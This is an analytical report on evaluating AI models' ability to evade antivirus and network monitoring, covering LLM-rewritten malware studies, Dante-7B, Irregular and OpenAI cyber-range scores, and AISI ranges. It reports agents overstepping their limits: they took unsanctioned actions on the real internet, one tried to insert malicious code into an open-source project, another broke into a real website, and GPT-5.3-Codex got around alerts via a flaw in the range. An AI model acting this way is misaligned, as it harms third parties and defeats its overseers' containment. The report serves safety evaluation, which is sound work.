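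Testing against an installed product takes more work. The evaluator sets up a machine with the product on it, runs the program, watches what happens and restores the machine before the next attempt. *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), describes tests with live threats as more realistic than standard scans of stored files, because they mimic malware running on a victim's machine. However, the result applies only to the product tested.

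Multi-engine scans are useful for screening. They can show that engines in general are less likely to recognise a rewritten program, and they let other researchers repeat a measurement cheaply. But using them as a substitute for product testing is an old mistake. *Man Myth Malware Multi Scanning* (Canto, 2011), a paper by staff of ESET and the company then behind VirusTotal, grew out of a dispute with a security organisation that had used them this way.

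### Connecting the product to its vendor

Modern antivirus products depend on their vendors' cloud services, so an evaluator must choose between testing them online and testing them in isolation. An isolated laboratory keeps malicious code from escaping and keeps the samples private, but it cuts the product off from reputation checks and the larger classifiers. A program that evades an isolated product may therefore have evaded only the smaller part of its defenses. In the Bad Rabbit case, everything that eventually stopped the ransomware happened on Microsoft's servers.

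If the evaluator connects the product to its vendor's remote services, the test includes the complete defence, but the evaluator no longer controls the test. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016, first adopted in 2009) points out that a tester cannot freeze remote services, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. The product may also send samples and other confidential data out of the laboratory. For an AI developer, this could mean giving a security company examples of what an unreleased model can write. Those examples give the vendor's customers some protection, but the developer may not have decided yet whether to tell anyone what the model can do.

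Submitting a sample may also make later attempts in the same test less likely to succeed, because the sample can reach antivirus companies. VirusTotal says it forwards malware to the companies that failed to detect it. A connected antivirus product can also send samples to its own vendor, as the Sophos attacker discovered.

This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an evaluator tests two equally capable models, one on Monday and the other on Thursday. On Monday, 20 of 100 programs get through. The vendor analyses them and improves its detection of similar code, so on Thursday only 12 of 100 get through. The evaluator would conclude that the model tested on Monday was much better at evasion. AMTSO warns of the same bias when testers examine products in sequence, because vendors have had more time to update the products tested later to detect each threat. The remedy is to run the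 tests as close together in time as possible. An evaluator can alternate between models so that neither always goes first.

AMTSO recommends several compromises. The tester can let the product reach its vendor's servers and block, redirect or slow all other traffic, so that the malware cannot attack strangers. This filtering may alter the result, because some products judge a program partly by the addresses it contacts. Testers can also agree with vendors, possibly under a formal non-disclosure agreement, on what data leaves the laboratory and on the testers' access to the vendor's server logs. They can also compare a product's protection with and without its remote resources. For an AI evaluation, it would make sense to run the isolated test first, before the vendor has seen anything, and the connected test afterwards.

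VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* keeps submitted files within the customer's organisation, but its results contain no antivirus verdicts, so paying for privacy doesn't solve the problem. Attackers have long had their own way around this. By 2011, Canto already thought criminals were increasingly likely to test malware in private or black-market laboratories.

Results also go out of date even if the evaluator submits no files, because vendors continually update their signatures and classifiers and may encounter similar code elsewhere. For long tests of products with remote components, AMTSO suggests publishing the version at the beginning or end of the test, together with the dates. The same applies to a model's evasion score, since a score from March reflects the defences in place in March. Repeating the test in September with the same files would mostly measure how well the vendor had learned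 to detect them. To find out whether the model can still evade the product, the evaluator needs new files from the model.

### LLMalMorph: rewriting known malware

*LLMalMorph* is one of the more carefully controlled academic tests. It used ten Windows malware programs whose source code was already public, including three kinds of information-stealing or remote-control malware and several kinds of ransomware. An openly available model, Codestral-22B, rewrote each program one function at a time, following six types of instruction. The researchers compiled the program after each function was rewritten and kept the result as a new variant, producing 618 in all.

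The 618 variants all derive from ten programs, and each contains the rewritten functions of the one before it plus one more, so they are not independent attempts. If an early change helps a program evade detection, every later variant in that series may benefit from it too.

The researchers scanned each variant three times with VirusTotal and with Hybrid Analysis, another service that combines several detection methods, and averaged the share of engines that flagged it. On VirusTotal, this detection rate was lower than the original's for 449 of the 618 variants (73%). The average drop was about 31 percentage points for the simplest program and 10 to 15 points for several more complex ones. The researchers had compiled the originals themselves, so the drop does not come merely from comparing new files with ones that engines had recognized for years.

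These variants were barely evasive. The detection rate for Dexter, a program that steals payment-card data, fell from 83% to an average of 72%, so an attacker would still need the victim to be using one of the remaining 28% of engines. The lowest VirusTotal rate that the paper specifies is about 29%. One variant fell to 6% on Hybrid Analysis, but that service sometimes skipped the antivirus engines and relied on its other methods, which raised some of the scores sharply and distorted the averages.

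To check that the variants still worked, the researchers ran them in a sandbox and compared the order of their requests to the operating system with that of the original. They accepted a variant if it kept at least 96% of the original sequence. They emphasise four programs for which at least two-thirds of the variants with lower detection passed this check. For the other six, the share ranged from 20% to 56% when detection was measured on VirusTotal. The lowest share was for part of the Conti ransomware, where the model had altered critical functions. About four in five of the Conti variants with lower detection were therefore probably broken, or at least no longer behaved like the original.

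The headline result against machine-learning classifiers needs even more caution. The researchers tried three classifiers, each with its cut-off set to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Two detected none of the ten original programs, so rewriting the programs could not have improved evasion. The third, Malgraph, detected four originals. Without the unmodified programs as a control, the researchers could have claimed a perfect evasion rate against two classifiers.

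The paper reports success rates of up to 91% against Malgraph. That was the highest rate among 24 combinations of program and instruction type, and in 15 of them no variant got past Malgraph. The rates also don't account for whether the variants passed the function check. The researchers say the type of rewriting that achieved 89% on one program and 71% on another was poor at preserving how those programs worked.

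Comparing the language model with a conventional tool gives the best indication of uplift. Malguise, which alters finished programs without a language model, produced one variant for each of the four programs that Malgraph had detected, and three of the four variants got past Malgraph. On VirusTotal, the language model's variants had average detection rates about 4 percentage points lower than Malguise's for three programs, and slightly higher for the fourth. The researchers call the improvements marginal. The comparison is slightly uneven because Malguise was optimised to defeat Malgraph, not the engines on VirusTotal, while the language model had no particular target.

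The work also required one of the researchers, an expert in this kind of malware, to spend 13.67 hours repairing code so that it would compile, or about 80 seconds per variant. That is very little labour, but it means the test measured a model with an expert's help. The researchers argue that an attacker with ordinary programming skill and some knowledge of Windows could make the same repairs, but they did not test this with less experienced people.

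### MalGEN: writing new programs

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) asked models to produce malware from a description of its purpose. They wrote 120 descriptions of multi-stage attacks and gave each to eight small open models (1.3 to 7 billion parameters) for both Windows and Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. Their system divided each attempt among agents that planned the program, wrote its parts and put them together.

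The system produced a runnable program in 977 cases (51%). A single model without the division of labour did so in 30% of cases. Faulty or incomplete code was the most common reason for failure, followed by missing software components and parts that did not fit together.

Saha and Shukla submitted the 977 programs to VirusTotal, which offers more than 75 engines. No engine flagged 45.7% of them. The figures for the individual models imply about 447 unflagged programs, or 23% of all 1,920 attempts. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated 400 variants with an older OpenAI model, compiled 211 of them and found that about 38% of the samples evaded detection. If that is 38% of the 211, it is 20% of the 400.

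Even 23% is not a functional evasion rate, because nobody confirmed that each program did what its description said. The researchers ran the programs in a sandbox and labelled their behaviour with ATT&CK techniques. Every program showed at least three tactics, which the researchers take as evidence of malicious behaviour in several stages. But two of the most common techniques were collecting system information and listing files, which plenty of ordinary software also does. The sandbox also had no network connection, so the test could not establish whether programs meant for data theft or remote control worked. The researchers think the lack of a connection may explain why they saw little of either behaviour.

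| Part of the test | *LLMalMorph* | Saha and Shukla |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ten known malicious programs | 120 written descriptions |
| Function check | Actions compared with the original's | Behaviour labels from a sandbox |
| Unmodified samples | Yes | None exist, since the programs are new |
| Harmless programs | Only in setting the classifiers' cut-offs | Only in training and testing their own classifiers |
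| Conventional tool | Malguise, on four programs | None |
| Expert repairs | 13.67 hours | None |

The lack of a harmless control matters more for Saha and Shukla because their system turns scripts into standalone programs with ordinary packaging software. When a program was flagged, usually only a few of the 75 engines flagged it, and they may have been reacting to the packaging. Submitting a few hundred harmless scripts, packaged the same way, on the same day would have shown whether the engines could tell the malicious programs from harmless ones at all. The behaviour labels need the same comparison.

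Saha and Shukla also trained seven simple classifiers on recordings of harmless and malicious programs running. The classifiers were right 85–94% of the time on test data of the same kind, but only 65–78% of the time on the generated programs. This suggests that the new malware behaved somewhat differently from the training examples, but that most of it could still be caught by its behavior, including, presumably, many programs that no engine on VirusTotal had flagged. The paper reports how many of the files flagged in the test on generated programs were malicious, which requires harmless files to be present, but it does not explain where those came from.

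Both studies used models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so their numbers are poor estimates of what an attacker could do today. They remain useful mostly for their test designs.

### Dante-7B and a full commercial product

The best-known result against an installed commercial product comes from Outflank, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking their systems with permission. Its specialist Kyle Avery adapted a small version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, to write evasive code. OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reports that this took about $1,500 and three months of work. The $1,500 evidently excludes Avery's time, and most attackers would find a specialist's time harder to obtain than the money.

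The resulting model, Dante-7B, has 7 billion parameters. Avery told the news site Dark Reading that it produced malware that completely bypassed Microsoft Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model from Anthropic and less than 0.5% for one from DeepSeek. Mott relays this account in *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*.

The gap between this 8% and the 45.7% from *MalGEN* doesn't show that Avery's specialised model was weaker, because his programs faced a full product with behavioural detection, while Saha and Shukla's faced a collection of mainly static scanners. A summary on Outflank's *MCP Beyond the Spec* page describes Dante-7B's output as functional as well as evasive, so the 8% is much closer to a functional evasion rate than any figure in the two academic papers.

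The gap between Dante-7B and the general models is harder to interpret. Outflank's *Black Hat USA Briefing*, the announcement of Avery's August 2025 talk, notes that major providers explicitly restrict this kind of work. Some of the general models' failures may therefore have been refusals or answers weakened by those restrictions. If so, the comparison shows what an attacker could get from those services at the time, but the models may have been capable of more. Better versions have since replaced all the general models tested.

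No independent team appears to have repeated the test, and Microsoft does not appear to have responded to it publicly. The claim comes from Outflank, a company that sells tools for practice attacks and had a conference talk to promote. But Outflank released the model, so anyone with a copy of Defender can check the result, which is not possible with most vendors' claims. Microsoft can also use the model to generate unlimited samples to learn from. The 8% therefore describes Defender in mid-2025, and a new test could well produce a different number.

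An attacker who can check the outcome privately may not mind a 92% failure rate, because he can discard the failures and keep trying. But Dante-7B's task was narrow. It writes loaders, small programs that start a larger attack tool on the victim's machine, and getting one past the product completes only one step of an intrusion.

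## Testing whether an AI agent can work undetected in a monitored network

An intruder inside a company's network risks detection with every action, which makes evading detection there harder than getting a single file past a scanner. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators run it as an agent that works through many steps using tools such as a command line. They place the agent in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising and scoring attacks, and give it a goal, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In a test of evasion, monitoring runs throughout, and the agent fails if it raises too many alerts.

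### How alerts add up

Suppose each action an agent takes has a probability *p* of raising an alert, whatever it did before. The chance that it completes *n* actions without any alert is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 3% and *n* at 32, the length of one of the simulated attacks described below, the chance of finishing without an alert is about 38%. If the evaluator tolerates up to two alerts, the same agent succeeds about 93% of the time. In practice, some actions are more likely to trigger alerts than others, and one repeated mistake may set off the same alert a dozen times. The formula therefore can't reliably predict a score, but it shows why a result means little unless the evaluator states how many alerts end a run.

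Evaluators also choose whether an alert blocks the action, locks the agent out, ends the run or is only recorded. Responses vary in real networks too. The federal agency in the GeoServer case took three weeks to notice its intruders, while another organisation might have isolated the machine within minutes. A range that ends the run at the first alert is therefore stricter than some real networks, while a range that only records alerts is more lenient than any well-staffed network.

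A simulated network also tends to lack ordinary activity, since it has no employees who log in late or install printers. This helps the agent by leaving fewer distractions to sort through, but it also makes the test harder, because an agent trying to pass for an administrator has none to imitate. The lack of activity also removes the main restraint on the defender, which is the risk of false alarms. Antivirus vendors keep their detection thresholds high to spare harmless programs, but in an empty network the evaluator can make the rules as sensitive as he likes. Evaluators could check for this by having a person carry out routine maintenance in the simulated network under the same rules. If that also triggers a lockout, the rules are stricter than most companies would tolerate.

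As with files, the test needs a control, here the same attack with monitoring switched off. An agent that reaches its goal in 9 of 10 runs without monitoring and 3 of 10 with it can evidently break in but has trouble avoiding detection. If it succeeds in only 3 of 10 runs both times, the problem is probably the attack itself, and the test provides little evidence about evasion.

### Irregular's Evasion challenges

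Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, has scored a series of OpenAI models on evasion using its Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks with a single objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* divides the challenges into three domains. Network Attack Simulation includes mapping a network and dealing with firewalls. Vulnerability Research and Exploitation covers finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Evasion covers avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

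The public descriptions of the Evasion tasks are hardly more specific than that. This is understandable, since details would help attackers and spoil the test for later models. OpenAI's description also mentions the ability to bypass "defensive controls", so the domain may include both tactics that MITRE now separates as Stealth and Defense Impairment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers that model's abilities and safety tests, describes how Irregular runs the challenges. The model had up to 1,000 turns per challenge and could search the web. It condensed its earlier work at intervals so that a long attempt didn't overflow its memory. When it broke its instructions by giving up or asking for hints, Irregular made it continue. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to bring out a model's best performance. A determined attacker would also tell the model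 to keep going, so a test that ended when the model first gave up would underestimate what the attacker could get from it.

Irregular ran each challenge several times and counted a run as a success if the model retrieved the flag. The published average success rate is the share of runs that succeeded on each challenge, averaged over the set. An average of 50% could come from a model that solves every challenge half the time, or from one that always solves half the challenges and never solves the rest. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the first model, because it will eventually get through every kind of defence in the set.

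The descriptions also leave unclear what happens when the model retrieves the flag but sets off an alert. If the challenge's defences block an agent they detect, retrieving the flag is good evidence of evasion. If they only report the agent, some of the successes may be intrusions that a real security team would have seen.

### OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario

In February 2026, OpenAI added several scenarios to its own cyber range for GPT-5.3-Codex, including one called EDR Evasion. The agent first exploits a network service to reach another machine, where it can find the network's detection rules. It then has to use those rules to avoid the defences. If it triggers too many of them at once, the range temporarily locks it out.

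The scenario favors the agent in two ways. The agent can read the rules that might detect it. Few real intruders can do this, and Cohen's adaptive threshold was meant to deny them this advantage. The lockout is also temporary, so the agent can wait and try again, whereas a real security team might use that time to remove it from the network.

Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex failed because it triggered too many alerts. In its first attempts it gained higher permissions, but by the time it reached the flag, it had set off so many alerts that the range blocked it from completing the task. It then got around the alerts through an oversight in the range, which OpenAI fixed (see the next section). OpenAI gives less detail about the other models that failed, so some may have got stuck before stealth became an issue.

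The model passes the scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. This is a form of pass at *k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If a model succeeds in a share *q* of trials, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶.

A model passes if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 20% of the time has a 97% chance. A pass could therefore come from a model that rarely succeeds or one that always does. A failure isn't conclusive either, because a model with a 17% success rate would still fail all 16 trials about one time in twenty.

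How much a single success matters depends on the attacker. A ransomware group with hundreds of possible victims can fail at fifteen companies and still extort the sixteenth. A spy who wants one ministry's files usually doesn't get that many attempts, because the first noisy failure may lead the ministry to change its defences. In the range, each of the 16 trials starts afresh, with a defender who has learned nothing from the earlier ones.

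OpenAI also measured stealth indirectly, with no defender taking part. It used CVE-Bench, a public set of tasks about breaking into web applications, to measure how consistently a model succeeds. OpenAI reasons that some defences detect large numbers of attempts, so an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt gives them less to detect. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a single successful attempt can also raise an alert, which the test would not have registered.

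### The scores

The table combines both tests. Irregular's columns give average success rates.

| Model | Evasion | Network attack | Vulnerability research | OpenAI's EDR Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53% | 100% | 80% | No result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 52% | 68% | 75% | Fail |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 86% | 72% | Fail |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 48% | 88% | 73% | Fail |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 98% | 92% | Pass |
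| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56%, later 51% | 98%, later 94% | 91%, later 85% | No result |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% | No result |

Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the average rose from 72% to 100% for vulnerability research and from 86% to 100% for network attacks, but barely changed for evasion, going from 53% to 52%. The next section covers possible reasons for this.

Network attack scores rose less steadily than those two endpoints suggest, because GPT-5.2 Thinking had already scored 100%. Irregular tested GPT-5.2 Thinking with its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and budget during a test) but ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool. That change may explain some of the apparent drop from 100% to 86%. Scores improved more clearly in vulnerability research, where every model before GPT-5.5 scored 80% or less and every later one scored at least 85%.

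Small differences in the Evasion column don't mean much either. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol 56% at release, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at 51%. The model's other two averages also fell, by 4 and 6 points, and Irregular doesn't explain the revision. Its separate set of long scenarios shrank from 11 to 10 in the same period, so it may have changed other parts of its tests. Since one model's score shifted by 5 points between two reports, an 8-point spread across seven models is no evidence of a trend.

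The models had similar average Evasion scores but failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 of the medium and hard Atomic Challenges at least once, so they lost points in Evasion only because they were inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22. It averaged 100% in the other two domains, so the two it never solved must have been Evasion challenges. Since its average Evasion score was still about the same as its predecessors', it must have solved at least some of the other Evasion challenges more reliably than they did.

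Over about seven months, OpenAI's models became much better at sustained attacks, but their flat Evasion scores showed no measurable gain in avoiding detection. The improvement appeared in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer scenarios, which requires a model to plan an attack, carry it through many stages and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios. OpenAI reported an average success rate of 11% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

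GPT-5.5 passed the EDR Evasion scenario, which four earlier models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists a pass in 14 of the range's 15 scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it doesn't give the number of successful trials, which would be far more useful than the word "pass". If each earlier model had its full 16 trials, together they had 64 without a valid success. If GPT-5.5 then succeeded just once in 16 trials, there was one success in 80, and it had a one-in-five chance of being GPT-5.5's even if all five models were equally capable. With three successes, the chance that all of them would be GPT-5.5's is below 1%.

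OpenAI attributes the model's better results across the range to persistence in exploiting weaknesses, and doesn't mention stealth. Persistence could well be enough to pass a scenario where the lockout is temporary and the model gets 16 trials. If so, the pass is compatible with Irregular's finding that GPT-5.5 evaded detection about as often as earlier models.

No later model's system card reports a result for this scenario. The cyber tests OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol don't include the range, and neither do those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The new tests mostly measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in hardened software. Irregular's 52% is therefore the only score for evading network defences in the cybersecurity section of Astra's card.

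Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists operational security, an attacker's discipline in avoiding detection, among the weaknesses that limit the model outside the laboratory. Irregular repeated that judgement for GPT-5.6 Sol and added that the model did worse when it had to make quick decisions. That would matter in a monitored network, where an intruder may have only minutes to react after an alert. For GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

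### The UK institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, runs larger ranges than OpenAI's. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never finished it. GPT-5.5 finished it in one of ten attempts in the tests for its release. OpenAI later reported scores of two of ten for GPT-5.5 and seven of ten for GPT-5.6 Sol.

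These figures show that models can chain many steps together, but they provide almost no information about stealth. When it tested GPT-5.5, AISI noted that its ranges lacked many features of real networks, including defensive tools. It therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly secured company networks with no active defenders, where the attacker already has access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes a similar warning about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. These ranges did not penalize an agent for actions that would have triggered alerts, and AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

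The missing penalty also affects how to interpret results from larger budgets. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text) per attempt on a range, and performance was still improving at that limit. Extra effort can only help in an unmonitored network, because a failed try uses up nothing but tokens. If the network is monitored, each additional try also risks detection, so the same budget might improve performance much less.

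AISI had recognised the problem early. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began with public capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, and moved to building its own ranges partly because the puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly. The paper describes designs with realistic network layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools. The ranges behind the GPT-5.5 results evidently fell short of those designs. After the Mythos Preview tests, AISI said it intended to simulate defended environments with endpoint detection and live incident response.

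A second range, Doing Life, partly tests whether an agent can work undetected. It has 23 steps and, according to OpenAI, roughly the same difficulty overall as The Last Ones, but with more protection, including antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and Doing Life in none.

The antivirus software may not explain the difference, because the two ranges differ in other ways too. Doing Life also disables outdated network protocols that attackers like to exploit, and its last steps may simply be hard. Even with antivirus software on every machine, GPT-5.6 Sol got almost to the end, reaching step 21 in three of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5 got that far once. The published summary doesn't report how many alerts the software raised, and alerts would not have affected the score because there was no defender to act on them. The best way to isolate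 the software's effect would be to run Doing Life once with it on and once with it off.

The comparison also shows why evaluators should distinguish hardening from monitoring. A hardened network is difficult to break into because its owner has fixed known flaws and removed unnecessary services. A monitored network may be easy to break into, but somebody is likely to notice. An agent with unlimited patience can eventually get into a hardened network, but on a monitored one, persistence alone may make it more likely to be caught.

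AISI has also had several leading models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of one of its own systems, with exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live version. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing, and it recommends the exercise to other defenders. Such an environment is closer to the problem an attacker faces than a purpose-built range is, because the detection rules have to coexist with a working system. Its drawbacks are that outsiders cannot rerun the test and that the owner should have fixed the weaknesses before the next model is tested.

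The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GPT-5.5 before release. It found that the model outperformed earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and on a benchmark for discovering flaws. Its experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks that included choosing targets. OpenAI gives only a short summary of this work, with no result on avoiding detection.

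### Tests that reached the public internet

An agent that can attack a simulated network can also attack a real one, so the evaluator has to keep it inside the simulation. In July 2026, two outside evaluators found that agents under test had acted outside it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both cases on 4 August and described them as separate from the breach of Hugging Face.

The first occurred at AISI, which was comparing a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos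 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had left internet access open, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI attributes their behaviour partly to persistence, since they had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt contributed by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and concedes that it did not revisit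 the decision quickly enough.

AISI also had nobody watching the runs live. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the activity within about an hour. The delay is only weak evidence of stealth, because AISI had permitted internet traffic and its general monitoring was not designed to supervise agents.

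Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. This is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because an average success rate treats each run as independent, but agents that share the public internet can help one another across runs, and even across models from different developers.

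In the second case, a misconfiguration connected Irregular's challenges to the internet, although Irregular had intended to keep them offline and had told the models they had no access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw to break into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July and informed other developers of related incidents in the same environment.

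Both evaluators changed their practices:

- AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, which it already used in its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.
- AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope, and it will check that each task has a solution by the intended route. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.
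- Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to its testing environment and began work on a paper about containing such tests.

OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review covers how they agree on the scope of a test, who approves internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers handle passwords and other credentials, and when they must stop a run and report an incident.

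The most important of these changes for evasion tests is probably live monitoring, because these tests need two separate layers. The agent is supposed to get past the first, which is part of the simulated network. The second surrounds the range to protect everyone else, so the agent must not be able to see it, alter it or learn its rules. If the evaluator uses the same software for both, a model that does well on the test has, by definition, shown that it can defeat the safeguard.

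However, tighter isolation may make a model do worse than it would for attackers, who use the internet. It also weakens any commercial security product in the range, as it does in antivirus tests. AMTSO's compromise, filtered internet access, would suit a range too, and evaluators could give the agent a local library of tools.

Isolation can also make scores harder to compare over time. GPT-5.3-Codex could search the web when it scored 53% on Evasion in early 2026. OpenAI reports that Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in sandboxes without public internet access. If that also ruled out web search, Astra scored 52% without a tool that GPT-5.3-Codex had.

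## What evasion scores do and do not show

A model that rarely evades detection can still pass a test that allows enough attempts. OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario allows 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance of evading detection on each one would pass more often than not.

Sixteen failures don't prove that a model can't do the task, either. The usual way to find the highest success rate still compatible with *n* straight failures is to ask which success rate *p* would produce them only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

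*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 17% for 16 trials. This is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. It falls slowly, roughly as 3/*n*, so an evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 failures in a row.

A pass leaves the success rate even more uncertain. A model that succeeds only 0.3% of the time would still pass 5% of the time, so a pass is consistent with any rate from about 0.3% to 100%. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed the scenario and GPT-5.5 passed it, but the plausible ranges for the two models overlap. If OpenAI had published that GPT-5.5 succeeded in, say, 8 of 16 trials, the range would shrink to roughly 25–75%. OpenAI gives more detail for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. It reports success with one attempt and with four, and the total tokens used across all four.

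Readers also can't calculate pass at *k* from an average success rate, because some tasks are harder than others. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4% with one attempt on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have solved almost 98% of them within five attempts. It actually solved 71.4%, so it must have had little or no chance on some tasks. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's 52% average on Irregular's Evasion challenges doesn't mean an attacker who tries five times will nearly always succeed.

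### When an alert ends the attack

Pass at *k* assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing except time and money. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, gets the attacker caught for good with probability *c*, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then

*s* / (*s* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *c*)ᵏ].

The table uses a 5% chance of success per attempt.

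| Chance that an attempt gets the attacker caught | Success within 16 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 100% |
| 5% | 41% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |

The first row applies to an attacker who tests malware privately against a copy of a security product that doesn't report to its vendor. The right metrics for this attacker are pass at *k* and the cost of all *k* attempts. A ransomware group with many possible victims is in nearly the same position, unless the companies that catch it share what they learned.

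A spy who wants one ministry's files may be in the last row. The relevant figure for him is the share of runs that reach the goal before the first alert, and extra attempts add little to his chances. If he has to return undetected several times, even that share overstates his chances, because an agent that succeeds 52% of the time has a 4% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Applying any of this to a real model requires *c*, the chance of getting caught, and neither OpenAI nor Irregular publishes it.

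### Why the Evasion average stayed flat

Irregular's average Evasion scores for seven OpenAI models stayed between 48% and 56%, while Astra reached 100% in both of the other domains. This pattern could reflect a real weakness in evasion, or it could be a result of the test itself.

A few very hard challenges may be holding the average down. Astra never solved two of the Evasion challenges, and Irregular doesn't say how many of the 22 Atomic Challenges belong to that domain. If every challenge has equal weight, there must be at least five, because two zeros out of four would cap the average at 50%, and Astra's was higher. If there are five, Astra averaged about 87% on the three it solved, and its two failures account for most of the missing points. If there are twelve, it averaged about 62% on the other ten, and the failures account for only about a third of the missing points.

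Irregular found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each solve all 22 challenges, so none of them is impossible. Those two models lost points because they didn't solve every challenge on every run, and they may have been far less reliable on some challenges than on others. Astra's two failures could be bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each run fails ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, and Irregular doesn't publish how many runs it made.

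The small number of challenges makes the average imprecise. AISI gives margins of error of 13 to 20 points for its pass-at-5 scores on expert tasks, which is consistent with a set of 21 tasks, and Irregular's Evasion set must be smaller. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than AISI's margins suggest, because every model faces similar challenges. But if Irregular ran eight challenges ten times each, chance alone could still move an average of 50% by up to about 11 points. A modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed, though a rise as large as the 28 points in vulnerability research between GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra would probably have been noticed.

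Irregular also changed the test between reports. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the first report on GPT-5.2-Codex, the model averaged 49% on Evasion, 79% on network attacks and 80% on vulnerability research. When Irregular ran the same model again for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model averaged 52%, 68% and 75%. The network average fell 11 points although the model hadn't changed. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex faced a subset of Irregular's challenges, so the selection may have differed as well as the harness. Such changes make small differences between models meaningless, but they are a poor explanation for the flat Evasion average, because they would have had to cancel out progress in Evasion at one release after another while leaving most of the progress in the other categories visible.

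Refusals could lower Evasion scores more than scores in the other domains, because a request to hide from security tools may look more like crime than a request to find a flaw does. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with most security research but to refuse or tone down help with creating malware, stealing credentials and chaining exploits. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards used in the released product, but did not state in its report whether the model itself still refused anything. Sol solved every challenge at least once, so it can't have refused any challenge on every attempt.

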